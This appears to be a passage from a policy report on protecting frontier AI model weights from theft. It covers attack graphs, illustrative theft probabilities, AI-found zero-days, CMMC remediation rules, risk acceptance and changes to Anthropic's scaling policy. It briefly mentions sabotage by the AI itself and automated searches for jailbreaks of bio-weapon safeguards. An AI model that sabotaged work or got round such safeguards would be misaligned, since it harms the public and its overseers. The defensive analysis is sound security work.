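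*Predictive Cyber-security Analytics Framework* (2015) traces graphical models of computer attacks to the US defense department in the late 1980s, and one of the earliest mathematical versions to Dacier and colleagues in 1994. Analysts drew most of the early models by hand, which was slow and led to mistakes in large networks. Tools that generated the graphs automatically appeared in the late 1990s. *Discovering, quantifying, and displaying attacks* (2016) lists a later method by Ou, Boyer and McQueen (2006) for generating graphs at larger scale. Such tools work mainly from known flaws in computers, so an assessor of weight security will still have to manually add steps such as bribing an employee or entering through an unlocked door.

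To find out which gaps matter most, the assessor can borrow the idea of a minimal cut set from reliability engineering, where it means a combination of failures that is just enough to bring down a system. For model weights, it is a set of safeguards whose joint failure lets a thief through, while any one of them is enough to close that route if it holds. A missing safeguard drops out of every set that contained it. If a set has only one safeguard left, the developer is relying on it completely, and if the set is empty, the path is open. (In graph theory, a "cut" is closer to the reverse, a set of connections that a defender could remove to separate the attacker from the target.)

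*A Predictive Framework for Cyber Security Analytics using Attack Graphs* (2015) describes several ways to reduce a whole attack graph to one number, including the length of the shortest path to the goal, the number of paths and their average length. The average can make security look much better than it is. If a developer knows of one two-step path and discovers another with ten steps, the average rises from two to six, but a thief can still take the two-step path.

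Most such metrics ignore how hard each flaw is to exploit and how flaws and paths depend on one another, according to *Efficient Attack Graph Analysis through Approximate Inference* (2016). Probabilistic metrics can account for both. *Composite Metrics for Network Security Analysis* (2020) describes one by Wang and colleagues that estimates the likelihood of attacks combining several flaws.

### A worked example

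Suppose an assessor finds three paths to a developer's weights and estimates a thief's chance of getting past each safeguard. The estimates are invented, and the last column shows the overall chance of theft if the developer lacks only that safeguard.

| Path | Safeguard | Chance of getting past it | Chance of theft without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | Promptly updated staff devices | 0.3 | 8.3% |
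| Network | Separate network for the weight servers | 0.3 | 8.3% |
| Network | Limit on the servers' output | 0.2 | 11.3% |
| Insider | Limits on who has access | 0.2 | 12.1% |
| Insider | Second approval for full copies | 0.1 | 21.8% |
| Physical | Two locked entrances, counted together | 0.1 | 8.6% |
| Physical | Encryption of stored weights | 0.05 | 13.4% |

A thief has to get past every safeguard on a path, so with all of them in place the chances are:

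- network: 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.2 = 1.8 percent
- insider: 0.2 × 0.1 = 2 percent
- physical: 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.5 percent.

If everything is independent and the thief tries all three paths, the chance that at least one works is

1 − (0.982 × 0.98 × 0.995) ≈ 4.2 percent

Without the output limit, the network path's chance rises to 9 percent and the overall chance to 11.3 percent. Without the second approval, the insider path's chance rises to 20 percent and the overall chance to 21.8 percent. The missing approval adds about two and a half times as much risk as the missing output limit. An assessor using the defense department's weights of five, three and one might still reasonably give both gaps five points.

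Losing a weaker safeguard can be worse than losing a stronger one, depending on which safeguards remain. Encryption is harder to defeat than the second approval, but without encryption, a thief still faces the locked entrances, which stop nine in ten attempts. Without the second approval, only the access limits remain, and they stop eight in ten.

Two gaps on one path are much worse than two on different paths. If the developer lacks the second approval and the output limit, the chance of theft is 27.6 percent. If it lacks the second approval and the access limits, no controls remain on the insider path, so the chance is 100 percent.

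### Why the ranking is more reliable than the total

The total of 4.2 percent depends heavily on the guesses behind it. Halving every probability in the table would lower the total to 0.8 percent, and doubling every one would raise it to 22.8 percent. There is no good way to find out which total is closest, because far too few leaks of leading models are known to test the estimate.

In all three versions, however, the second approval is the worst safeguard to lose. An assessor who is too optimistic about everything will get the total wrong, but may still correctly identify which gap leaves the least protection in place. The rest of the ranking is less stable. The output limit is the fourth-worst safeguard to lose with the original estimates, fifth-worst with the halved ones and second-worst with the doubled ones.

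Assuming independence causes similar trouble. RAND's experts warned that some staff, for example in legal departments, may have emergency access to all the relevant encryption keys, which bypasses many of the usual defenses. If a thief has a 5 percent chance of taking over an emergency account that gets past all three network safeguards at once, the total more than doubles, to 9.0 percent, but the seven gaps stay in the same order. Better algorithms can handle dependence between steps, but someone still has to supply the probabilities.

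Thieves also choose their paths, and there may be many thieves. One who tried only the best path would have a 2 percent chance of succeeding. If 20 independent operations each tried all three paths, there would be a 58 percent chance that at least one would succeed. In both cases, the second approval is still the worst safeguard to lose.

A path missing from the drawing can do more damage to the ranking. An insider with access might avoid asking for a full copy and instead slip the weights past the output limit a little at a time. This fourth path has only two safeguards, the access limits and the output limit, both of which are already in the table. Adding it raises the total to 7.5 percent and changes the order of the gaps:

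| Missing safeguard | Chance of theft, three paths | Chance of theft, four paths |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on who has access | 12.1% | 28.4% |
| Limit on the servers' output | 11.3% | 27.6% |
| Second approval for full copies | 21.8% | 21.8% |

The second approval falls from first place to third because an insider can now bypass it. The assessor's time is therefore better spent looking for more paths than refining the probabilities.

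No drawing will include every path. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that their own list of 44 vectors isn't exhaustive, and RAND expects capable attackers to have methods unknown to security experts. But an assessor can check a drawing against a red team's results. Before the exercise, the assessor records which paths look easiest, without telling the team. If the team gets in by a route that isn't in the drawing, the assessor should add the route and rank the gaps again. This is a fairly weak test, since one team can try only a few routes, but it at least compares the drawing with an actual attack.

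Given these weaknesses, an assessor should report each gap's class and approximate rank, but not the total probability. Gaps that open an attack path on their own come first. The assessor can then rank the others by how few or how weak the remaining safeguards are, and treat close results as ties. For example, the 12.1 and 11.3 percent in the first table are too close to justify fixing one gap before the other.

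### Disagreement about which measures matter most

Even RAND's experts might rank the gaps differently, because they disagreed about which measures contribute most to security. Drawing the attack paths makes such disputes more specific, though it doesn't settle them. For example, two experts who disagree about honeypots can discuss whether an intruder would touch a decoy before reaching the weights, and whether anyone would respond in time. A test could answer both questions for a particular developer.

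If the dispute remains, the assessor can rank the gaps under each view. In the example, an enthusiast might believe that honeypots would stop half of the thieves on the network path. On that view, the total would be 3.4 percent with honeypots and 4.2 percent without them, a difference of less than one percentage point. The three worst safeguards to lose are the same whichever expert is right, so here the developer can decide what to fix first without resolving the dispute.

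The experts overwhelmingly agreed on prioritizing modern, well-implemented security infrastructure, which lets the security team control and monitor its systems, and confidential computing, which they saw as the strategic next step for protecting weights. Mapping the attack paths would also give both a high priority, because each can affect many paths at once. A weakness in the login system can undermine safeguards across the company. Confidential computing, if it works as intended, protects the weights even from a thief who has broken into the server.

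### How AI has changed the 2024 scores

RAND marked seven attack vectors as ones that could change very rapidly: social engineering, password cracking and all five AI-specific attacks. It didn't mark any of the four that involve exploiting software flaws to run unauthorized code. RAND's scores for those four now look the most out of date, because AI models have become much better at finding and exploiting such flaws.

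The security company Forescout reports that two 2026 models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2.5, can find and exploit flaws without complex prompts, which lets inexperienced people carry out this kind of attack. Its researchers used AI to find four zero-days in OpenNDS, software that runs login pages for public Wi-Fi. They had missed one of the four in an earlier manual analysis. Forescout also cites Anthropic's Project Glasswing, in which a non-public model found thousands of zero-days in major operating systems and browsers.

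APNIC's *Finding zero days with any model* (2026) describes one such attempt. With some manual steering, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a program that tested a single function of the OpenBSD operating system on a huge range of inputs. It isolated the trigger for a bug, a difference of two sequence numbers out of 4.3 billion, and then reliably crashed a live virtual machine. But Claude was replicating a known bug, which is easier than discovering one, and crashing a machine falls far short of stealing data from it.

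As of July 2026, AI agents were still failing against harder targets. The security company ZeroPath tested whether they could find a zero-day in the internet's most important software and use it to run their own code remotely. ZeroPath's *Introducing CatastropheBench* (2026) reports that all the models scored zero. Developers have released stronger models since then, so that result may no longer hold.

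AI may also make known flaws more dangerous. A published patch shows attackers what was wrong with the old version, and they can exploit the flaw on any machine that hasn't installed the update. Anthropic tested models by giving them the public code changes from 18 security patches for Firefox's JavaScript engine and checking the exploits they produced. It argues that if even Firefox's delays between publishing a fix and getting it to users are long enough for attackers to exploit, most other software's delays are too long. RAND's short SL3 deadlines for critical updates therefore probably matter more than they did in 2024.

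How soon weaker attackers benefit depends partly on which models they can get. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has found that the most capable models have consistently been closed, meaning people can use them only through the developer's interface. Models with downloadable weights have been less capable, though AISI says it is unclear by how much or whether the gap is closing. Kimi K2.5's weights are downloadable, so at least some of these abilities are already beyond any developer's control.

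Higher scores would move measures to lower RAND security levels. RAND gave OC1 attackers a 1 for finding individual zero-days. If the right score is now 2, RAND's threshold would put measures against that vector in SL1 instead of SL2. If OC2's score for access to zero-days at scale rose from 1 to 2, measures against that vector would move from SL3 to SL2.

The change could also weaken SL3 itself. RAND points out that an attacker with 50 zero-days is a very different threat from one with two, because the first can overcome software monitoring and modest layered defenses. If criminal groups can now find dozens of zero-days, a developer could have every SL3 measure in place and still fail to stop the attackers SL3 is meant to stop.

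A change that affects only some safeguards can also change how the gaps rank. In the worked example with three paths, suppose AI doubles a thief's chance of getting past the updated devices and the separate network, from 0.3 to 0.6 each. The total rises from 4.2 to 9.5 percent. The output limit then becomes the worst safeguard to lose, because losing it would raise the total to 37.6 percent, compared with 26.1 percent for losing the second approval.

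Attackers won't get all the benefit, since developers can use the same models to find and fix flaws in their own systems. There is no agreed way to work out the net effect. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) lists frameworks for connecting AI capabilities to cybersecurity outcomes among the work the field still needs to do. The experts consulted for the paper ranked protocols for auditing AI companies seventh in importance. The paper discloses that some of its researchers work for Irregular, a company that sells such audits.

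Until someone develops a better method, assessors will have to update the scores themselves. AI increases what an amateur can do with OC1's small budget. An assessor can raise OC1's scores or treat an amateur with a capable model as an OC2 attacker, but should not do both, because that would count AI's effect twice. The red team should use the best models that attackers at the target level could obtain, and the assessor should list those models and the date of the scores beside the ranking.

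## Credit for gaps with a remediation plan

After an assessment, most developers will promise to close the gaps the assessor found. A promise doesn't protect the weights from theft, but a developer that will finish the work by June is in a better position than one that hasn't started planning. The assessor needs a rule for how much credit to give a remediation plan, and the US defense department has a fairly precise one.

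### What a plan contains

US agencies call a remediation plan a plan of action and milestones, or POA&M. The Code of Federal Regulations defines it as a document that lists the tasks to complete, the resources they need, the milestones along the way and a date for each. For weight security, the plan should also name an owner and say what evidence will prove that the gap is closed. One entry might look like this:

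| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Gap | Staff sweep rooms that hold weights for unauthorized devices every three months; SL3 expects monthly sweeps |
| Owner | Head of physical security |
| Resources | Two more technicians and $150,000 |
| Steps | Hire by February 15; sweep by March 1, April 1 and May 1 |
| Proof of closure | Three sweep records, and a trial in which the team finds every device the assessor has hidden |

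The developer should agree to the proof before starting the work, or it may settle for something easier when the deadline approaches.

CMMC requires a remediation plan for every requirement marked NOT MET, however serious the gap, but the requirement stays NOT MET and the contractor still loses the points. Under stricter conditions, a contractor with a plan can receive "conditional" status, which lets it win contracts before it has closed every gap.

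### The CMMC rule for conditional status

At Level 2, where contractors must meet the 110 requirements of NIST SP 800-171, a contractor gets conditional status only if it satisfies three conditions:

- Its score divided by 110 is at least 0.8, which means a score of 88 or more.
- No gap in the plan is worth more than one point, except encryption that is in use but not validated, which costs three.
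- The plan doesn't include any of six named requirements. These cover external connections, information on public systems, the system security plan, visitor escorts, physical access logs and the management of physical access.

Here is how the rule treats six imaginary contractors:

| Gaps | Score | Conditional status |
|---|---|---|
| 22 eligible one-point gaps | 88 | Yes |
| Unvalidated encryption and 19 eligible one-point gaps | 88 | Yes |
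| 23 eligible one-point gaps | 87 | No |
| No limit on who can log in | 105 | No |
| Multifactor authentication only for remote and privileged users | 107 | No |
| Unescorted visitors | 109 | No |

The rule sets a minimum score, but missing certain requirements rules out any status regardless of score. A contractor that meets 109 of the 110 requirements gets no status if the one it misses is limiting who can log in, while another that meets 88 can qualify.

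The veto excludes nearly every gap worth more than one point, so the main effect of the minimum score is to limit the number of one-point gaps to 22, or to 19 if encryption is unvalidated. This makes the rule easy to adapt to RAND's measures, which have no point values. An assessor needs only a list of gaps that can't wait and a limit on the number of other gaps.

All five one-point requirements on the excluded list also belong to CMMC Level 1, which doesn't allow remediation plans at all. That probably explains why the list includes keeping visitor logs, though a missing log is hardly the worst gap a contractor could have. The other Level 1 requirements are worth three or five points, so the second condition already excludes them. A contractor seeking Level 2 therefore can't defer any Level 1 requirement. Level 3 is stricter still. A contractor needs a perfect Level 2 score to begin, and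 can defer at most four of the 24 Level 3 requirements and none of seven named ones, such as having a security operations center.

A contractor with conditional status has 180 days to close its gaps and pass a closeout assessment, which covers only the requirements in the plan. If it fails, the status expires, the government can use its standard contractual remedies, and the contractor can't win further contracts that require that status until it earns a new one. The final status keeps the date of the conditional one, so deferring the work doesn't extend the certificate.

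The rule has two weaknesses. A contractor that assessed itself also does its own closeout assessment, and self-assessment has been the usual route since the department suspended CMMC's third-party phase in July 2026. The section on remediation plans also doesn't bar a contractor whose conditional status has expired from seeking another with the same gap. An assessor of weight security should use an independent closeout assessment and allow only one plan per gap.

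### Temporary deficiencies

The temporary deficiencies that CMMC counts as MET usually arise after a contractor has put a safeguard in place. The Code of Federal Regulations gives the example of validated encryption software that needs a security update. A laboratory validated the old version but not the updated one, so the contractor must either keep a known flaw or use an unvalidated product. It can install the update and record the deficiency in an operational plan of action, which is separate from the POA&M.

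| | Gap found at assessment | Temporary deficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Usual cause | The contractor never fully met the requirement | Something changed after the contractor met it |
| Finding | NOT MET | MET, if the contractor reviews the problem and shows progress |
| Document | POA&M | Operational plan of action, in any format |
| Deadline | 180 days for conditional status | None |
| Closeout assessment | Yes | No |

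The classification can decide whether a contractor gets a status. Suppose a contractor's protection against malware, a five-point requirement, isn't working on the day of the assessment. If the contractor never installed it properly, the score is 105 and the contractor gets no status. If a faulty update broke it last week and a fix is on the way, the contractor can score 110. The assessor should ask for evidence, such as old logs, that the safeguard once worked.

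The distinction is fair to the contractor, which may have done nothing wrong, but a thief can exploit either gap. RAND's SL3 measure on software updates handles such gaps better, because a system that misses its update deadline loses access until somebody updates it. An assessor could apply the same principle to any safeguard that directly protects the weights. If the safeguard broke, the assessor would mark the item unmet unless the developer cut off access through the affected system.

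Missing evidence is a different problem from a missing safeguard. In Level 3 assessments, a contractor has ten business days after the active assessment period to submit more evidence that it meets a requirement, if the assessors haven't yet delivered their report. A similar window would suit items marked "not determined", which may need a document rather than a six-month plan.

### How remediation plans work in other sectors

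*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) derives RAND's four foundations of a working regime from case studies of US security rules. The paper gives its sample as seven regimes, although one of its tables lists eight.

The research found that regulators use penalties sparingly, mostly for serious, repeated or willful violations. Organizations that fall short usually get a chance to correct the problem first. To stay in good standing under the rules for health records, chemical plants and government cloud services, they often have to follow a remediation plan with specific steps and deadlines.

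That shows plans are common, but not that organizations finish them. Public data on security performance was too limited for Mitch and colleagues to conclude which regimes produce the best security. The study has no completion rates, so we can't tell from it whether 180 days is realistic or how many plans run late.

The study does show how follow-up can fail. The US health department's staff of investigators shrank by 30 percent between 2010 and 2023, and at one point it had 60 investigators for more than a million organizations, or about one for every 17,000. When the department began auditing organizations that had assessed themselves, it found widespread noncompliance. In the payment card industry, some scanning tools did not consistently detect known flaws, and companies with serious weaknesses received certificates. A clean scan is therefore weak evidence that a developer has closed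 a gap. The government can also no longer enforce the chemical plant rules, because its legal authority lapsed in 2023.

Some of these problems would be smaller for AI. There are only a few leading developers, so a regulator could follow each plan closely. Mitch and colleagues sketch a regime in which developers would have 90 days to fix moderate problems and 30 days for critical ones, with monthly check-ins. A developer that missed its deadlines could face fines, public disclosure or a temporary halt to training. Fines for critical violations would start at $10 million, plus daily penalties, but they suggest capping the total at a share of revenue, such as 2 percent.

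CMMC withholds its status until the contractor has fixed serious gaps, while this proposed regime gives developers a shorter deadline to fix them. Under the proposal, a remediation plan doesn't earn a passing grade, because a developer returns to good standing only after completing it.

### Which SL3 gaps could wait

The case against waiting is stronger for gaps that expose the weights directly, because nobody can take back a stolen copy. In the earlier example with three attack paths, a thief had a 4.2 percent chance of success with every safeguard in place and a 21.8 percent chance if the developer lacked a second approval for full copies. Suppose, for illustration, that these are annual chances and that the risk is constant through the year. If *p* is the annual chance, then

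chance of theft in *d* days = 1 − (1 − *p*)^(*d*/365)

Over 180 days, the chance is 2.1 percent with every safeguard in place and 11.4 percent if the second approval is missing throughout. If the developer adds the approval after 30 days, the chance over the same 180 days is 3.7 percent. The inputs are invented, but the example shows why a single 180-day limit is too generous for some gaps.

An assessor could recognize a provisional SL3 plan under these conditions:

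1. The developer meets every SL1 and SL2 measure.
2. It meets at least 32 of the 40 new SL3 measures, which is the same 80 percent that CMMC uses.
3. No gap opens a path to the weights, alone or together with the other gaps in the plan.
4. Each gap has the shortest realistic deadline, and none has more than 180 days.
5. Someone independent confirms each fix.

The second condition is the least certain, since CMMC's rule gives no reason for using 80 percent. The third matters more because CMMC checks gaps one at a time, and eight gaps that are harmless separately may be dangerous together. In the earlier example of weight servers that share the office network and lack an output limit, the developer would have to fix one gap before it could postpone fixing the other.

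The table applies the third and fourth conditions to some possible gaps:

| SL3 gap | Could it wait? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| No risk register | Yes | The attack paths don't change |
| No honeypots | Yes, if no path relies on their alarms | Other safeguards still stand in the way |
| Security team two people below the minimum | Yes | Hiring takes time, and the existing safeguards still work |
| No advanced red-teaming yet | Yes | An elite team may need months, though it could find paths the assessor missed |
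| Research tools that give full access to the weights | No | An authorized user could copy them today |
| One locked door on a path to the machines | No | An intruder has only one barrier to defeat |
| 130 people with output-limited access, where the ceiling is 100 | No | The developer can withdraw 30 permissions in a day |

A developer has other options when a gap can't wait for the planned fix. SL3 accepts staffed checkpoints as well as locked entryways, so the developer with one door could post a guard while it builds a second. It could also move the weights to another site. If researchers' tools give them full access to the weights, the developer could remove the weights from those tools until it has built a restricted interface. That would slow research, but the developer could bear the delay more easily than the public could bear a theft.

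CMMC's list of deferrable gaps would be a poor guide here because it includes the three one-point requirements most relevant to insiders taking weights: control of data flows, separation of duties and training on insider threats.

Even when a developer meets all five conditions, it should stay at SL2 until the closeout, with the plan reported beside the level, for example as "SL2; five SL3 gaps due by June 30". A regulator or customer can give the developer more time without pretending that it already has the protection. The main argument for awarding SL3 at once is that developers might be more open about gaps that don't lower their level. If nobody plans to close a gap, the developer needs a formal decision to accept the risk instead of a remediation plan.

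### SL4 and SL5 work that takes years

A developer can't build an SL4 data center in 180 days. Extending the deadline to three years would let the developer claim most of the credit long before the building protected anything. But ignoring the work would hide the difference between a developer that has started construction and one that hasn't.

It makes more sense to report a long project separately and give it no credit toward the level. The developer should divide the project into milestones that an assessor can inspect, perhaps every six months. For a data center, these might be a signed lease, a finished shell, working barriers, a successful test of the isolated network and the transfer of the first weights. Money spent is a poor milestone, since an expensive project can still be late. If the developer misses a date, the report should show the original date beside the new one, so readers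 can see how far the project has slipped.

Once the building is ready, an ordinary 180-day plan may be enough for the remaining work. The SL5 Task Force starts with the slowest measures for the same reason.

The deadline should also depend on when the developer will need the protection. If a model that requires SL4 will exist in one year and the building will take three years to finish, even a realistic plan leaves the weights exposed for two years. The developer could keep that model in a smaller facility that already meets SL4, or delay training it.

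### Anthropic's public roadmap

Anthropic (2026) publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a set of dated goals for security and other areas of safety. It resembles a remediation plan, but Anthropic chooses the goals, can change them and decides whether it has met them.

| | CMMC conditional status | Anthropic's roadmap |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the requirements | The defense department | Anthropic |
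| Amount required | A score of 88, with no excluded gaps | A "strong majority" of listed security improvements |
| Deadline | 180 days | July 1, 2027 for the main security goal |
| Who checks the result | The contractor or an outside assessor, depending on the route | Anthropic |
| If the work is late | The status expires | Anthropic reports the missed goal |

The main security goal covers many improvements to internal systems. Anthropic introduces it by saying that security is "fundamentally about the strength of the weakest link", yet it aims to complete only a strong majority of them. If there were 20 improvements and Anthropic finished 16, the weakest link could be among the other four. Completing a majority therefore can't show that the company has reached a RAND level, though it is a reasonable target for a large engineering program. To show that, Anthropic would also need to name the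 improvements it can't leave out.

The deadline may also be too late. Anthropic considers it plausible that by early 2027 its systems could automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams, and it recommends security roughly in line with SL4 across the industry once systems can do this. Its main security goal is due several months after early 2027. Anthropic expects to achieve most of its goals by the time such systems arrive, and they may arrive after early 2027, but the published deadline doesn't guarantee that the main goal will be met first.

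One of Anthropic's earlier goals illustrates the problem with self-grading. According to *Previous goals* (2026), the company planned a small, extremely secure prototype of its research environment, including isolated networks and matching physical controls. In May 2026 it moved the first phase's deadline from May 15 to September 30 so that staff could work on the main security goal. In October it reported that it had "broadly achieved" the substantive parts of the prototype goal but had not focused on the physical controls.

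Under CMMC's method, one missing objective would normally fail the whole requirement. That may be too harsh here, because the first phase formally required only an inventory of components and a preliminary analysis of costs and timelines, and Anthropic produced the inventory. An outside assessor might have agreed with Anthropic's grade, but readers have to rely on the company's judgment about which parts of the goal were substantive.

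Another goal had a much clearer test because Anthropic had said in advance what it would compare. It wanted to automate the search for ways around its safeguards against biological and chemical weapons misuse, and to do at least as well as the participants in its bug bounty program, who earn rewards for finding such weaknesses. The system matched or beat the best human submission in all 24 comparisons. Anthropic still graded itself, and this goal wasn't about weight security.

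Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) calls the roadmap's goals public goals, not "hard commitments". The company must report missed goals and changes to the roadmap in its periodic Risk Reports. Roughly once a year, it also commissions an outside review of whether it followed the policy's main procedures, not whether its security improved.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi called an earlier version of the policy "a plan of action, not a set of commitments" and objected that Anthropic would judge the strength of its own safety arguments. The criticism is fair, though Anthropic is open about the goals' status and keeps an archive of old versions and dates. Outsiders know about the May delay and the missing physical controls only because the company disclosed them.

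An assessor can use the roadmap as evidence of what Anthropic intends to do and how often it changes its target dates. A goal would earn credit as a remediation plan only if Anthropic specified the RAND measure it addresses and the gap that remains, and someone outside the company confirmed the fix.

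## Formal risk acceptance and waivers

A developer that decides not to close a gap can handle it formally through a risk acceptance or a waiver, both of which leave the gap open. In a risk acceptance, a responsible official records the gap and decides to operate with it. In a waiver, someone with authority over a requirement releases the developer from meeting an item or having it assessed. For example, if a developer has no honeypots, its security chief could accept the risk that an intruder goes unnoticed for longer, or a customer whose contract calls for SL3 could waive that item.

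RAND has no waiver procedure because it never set up a compliance regime. A customer or regulator can waive its own requirement to meet a RAND level, but the waiver doesn't change what RAND's experts thought a system needs to reach that level.

### How US agencies accept risk

NIST's *Risk Management Framework for Information Systems and Organizations* (SP 800-37, 2018) has a named senior official, the authorizing official, decide whether an agency may start using a system. Before deciding, the official receives the security plan, the assessors' findings and the remediation plan, and considers the remaining risk to the agency, individuals, other organizations and the country.

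The official signs a document that states the decision, any terms and conditions, and an end date. If the agency monitors the system closely enough, regular reviews can replace the end date. Staff can prepare the paperwork, but the official can't delegate the acceptance of risk and must be a government employee.

An accepted deficiency doesn't need an entry in the remediation plan, but it stays in the assessment report. The agency thus keeps the finding separate from its decision about the finding, and an assessor of weight security should do the same.

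FedRAMP applies this model to cloud services, and each agency's official still decides whether to accept the risk of using one. Providers have traditionally filed three kinds of deviation request for individual flaws. In the first two, they argue that a finding is a false positive or that a flaw is less dangerous in their system than its rating suggests. They ask the government to accept a known problem only in the third, where they argue that fixing it would break something the system needs.

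FedRAMP's 2025 rules on detecting and responding to vulnerabilities require a provider to label a flaw "accepted" and explain why if it has not fully fixed or mitigated the flaw within 192 days of evaluating it, or doesn't intend to. This prevents the provider from describing an old flaw as work in progress forever. An assessor could similarly require a developer that misses the 180-day deadline in its remediation plan to close the gap or have someone sign to accept the risk.

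A CMMC waiver, by contrast, removes only the assessment. In very limited circumstances, a senior acquisition official can leave the CMMC requirement out of a contract, but the contractor must still meet every applicable security requirement. The department's July 2026 suspension of third-party assessments had much the same effect on many contracts at once. For scoring, an item with such a waiver is unverified rather than met.

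### Who can accept a risk that falls on outsiders

Unlike an agency's authorizing official, who answers for a public body, a developer's executive would be accepting a risk that falls largely on people outside the company, who have no say in the decision.

Suppose, for illustration, that a safeguard costs $20 million a year and lowers the annual chance of theft by two percentage points. If a theft would cost the company $500 million, the safeguard saves it an expected $10 million a year, so the company does better by accepting the gap. If a theft would also do $10 billion of harm to others, the total expected saving is $210 million a year. An honest and careful executive could therefore wrongly accept the gap by counting only the company's losses.

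The argument for letting a company officer sign a waiver is that the officer knows the system, controls the budget, can act quickly and, if named, has a reputation to lose. But the officer may have a launch date to meet, and often also decides whether the safeguard gets funded.

A board can overrule that officer and take a longer view, but its members may know little about security, and their main duty is usually to the company. Under version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, approve each Risk Report. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that the company consults on policy changes, must also approve it if the decision to proceed depends heavily on the risks other developers already impose.

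It makes more sense for an independent reviewer to comment publicly on a risk acceptance and for someone else to sign it. The reviewer has less to gain from a lenient decision, but can't fund a fix, won't bear the consequences of a theft, and, if they signed, would have to judge their own decision at the next assessment. Anthropic's criteria bar reviewers with a financial interest in the company and call for public comments within 30 days.

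A government can represent the people at risk, and its intelligence agencies may know which attackers are active. But the government may also be slow, short of expertise or eager to use the model itself. Anthropic thinks the best way to apply its industry recommendations is probably for third parties to oversee all relevant developers and judge whether their safety arguments are adequate. Until such third parties exist, nobody outside the developer can accept the risk on the public's behalf.

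The choice of signatory could depend on what the gap does to the attack paths:

| Effect of the gap | Who signs | Longest term |
|---|---|---|
| Opens no path to the weights | Senior officer who isn't responsible for the product | 12 months |
| Opens a path only with another gap | Board, after an independent reviewer has commented | 6 months |
| Opens a path alone | Government official with authority over the developer; otherwise nobody | Set by that official |

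The time limits are judgment calls. If a gap by itself opens a path to the weights and no government official can sign off on it, the developer should cut off access to the weights or move them until it has closed the gap.

### Anthropic's 2025 change on insiders

A developer can also make a gap disappear by changing its own standard. Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard is the best-documented example.

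In version 2.1 of its policy, from March 2025, Anthropic promised controls against "most insider risk" and excluded only highly sophisticated insiders whom a state had compromised. In version 2.2, which took effect on May 14, it promised to mitigate only "basic" insider risk, meaning risk from people with no access to systems that process model weights. Anyone who had lasting access to those systems, or could request temporary access, now counted as a "sophisticated" insider, even without any particular hacking skill, and was out of scope.

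Eight days later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model under the new standard (*Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections*, 2025). The paper presents the use of this standard as a precaution, since Anthropic's policy let it apply a higher standard than it was sure a model needed.

Anthropic gave two reasons for the narrower scope. The standard applied to models that could help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. For these models, Anthropic worried about large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which it thought more likely to result from a jailbreak (a way around the model's safeguards) than from theft. It added that the few employees able to steal a model didn't change the risk much. The standard also applied to models that could do an entry-level researcher's job, and for these Anthropic worried mainly about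 sabotage by the AI itself.

Critics objected that one thief could publish the weights, which would give an unguarded model to the large numbers of people Anthropic was worried about. They added that organized cybercriminals, whom the standard still covered, often break in by taking over an employee's account, and that nobody outside the company knew how many employees the exclusion covered. The timing also made it look as if Anthropic had lowered the standard because it couldn't meet it, although the company's changelog doesn't say whether it would have met the old wording. On its public update page, Anthropic called the change "a minor revision".

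The objection about stolen accounts is strong, but an assessor can partly answer it by treating a criminal with an employee's password as an outside attacker. The timing is weaker evidence, because a company often learns what a standard involves only when it has to apply it. A late change can therefore be reasonable, although this one left outsiders almost no time to comment.

Anthropic did not accept a gap here, at least not publicly, and Version 2.2 had no ordinary procedure for doing so. If the company couldn't meet the standard, it had to use interim measures that gave the same level of assurance. If those weren't adequate, it had to impose stronger restrictions, which for security meant deleting the weights. Because Anthropic narrowed the standard, it needed neither interim measures nor stronger restrictions for the excluded insiders.

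Anthropic needed the board's approval to change the rule, whereas the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer could decide by themselves that the company met it. But outsiders don't learn what risk remains under the old rule when the board approves a new one.

Anthropic documented a smaller case more clearly in 2024, so readers can see both the requirement it missed and the one that replaced it. It reported that it had finished a round of model evaluations three days after its three-month deadline, then extended the interval to six months and explained that the shorter one encouraged rushed testing.

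An assessor using RAND's levels can avoid most of this difficulty by scoring against RAND's full list. Suppose a developer meets all of the 40 new SL3 measures except the insider threat program. If it drops insiders from its own standard, it can report 39 out of 39, but its RAND score is still 39 out of 40.

### The 2026 rewrite and SL4

In version 2.2, Anthropic also promised to require at least an "ASL-4 Security Standard" once AI could dramatically accelerate its own development. This standard would protect the weights from state-level adversaries, but Anthropic never defined it. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a post on the research blog of the policy organization GovAI, Williams and Freund equate it with RAND's SL4, though "state-level adversaries" could also describe the attackers at SL5.

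Version 3.0 took effect on February 24, 2026. It lists SL4 among Anthropic's recommendations for the whole industry. In its own plan, Anthropic promises to maintain or improve its existing ASL-3 protections and to research stronger security. Anthropic therefore kept its current safeguards but withdrew a commitment to stronger ones, as Williams and Freund also conclude.

The main reason Anthropic gave for dropping a promise equivalent to SL4 is that the danger depends on what every developer does. If one company paused to improve its security while others continued, the companies with the weakest protection would set the pace. In its announcement, Anthropic added that it was often unclear whether a model had crossed a threshold, that the political climate was against regulation, and that a single company would struggle to meet the higher requirements. It also cited RAND's 2024 view that SL5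 was not yet possible, which is fairly weak support for a decision about SL4.

Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, defends the change in a personal capacity in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He points out that Anthropic could always revise its policy and had warned that it might do so if other developers didn't make similar commitments. He also wants people to judge each revision on its merits, without presuming that a change is bad.

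The blogger thezvi objects that Anthropic abandoned many earlier commitments, including one not to proceed if that would be dangerous, and asks whether the company benefited from people relying on them. Williams and Freund worry that Anthropic is now more likely to release models with unacceptable risks and that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies. They also argue that a report admitting high risk won't prompt the public reaction that a pause would. On balance, they still prefer an honest statement of what the company will do to a promise it wouldn't keep. Anthropic has since added that it would strongly consider a pause even when the policy doesn't require one.

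Both sides have a point, but they disagree about what Anthropic should promise. Moving SL4 from a developer's requirements to its recommendations does not by itself change how much of SL4 the developer has in place.

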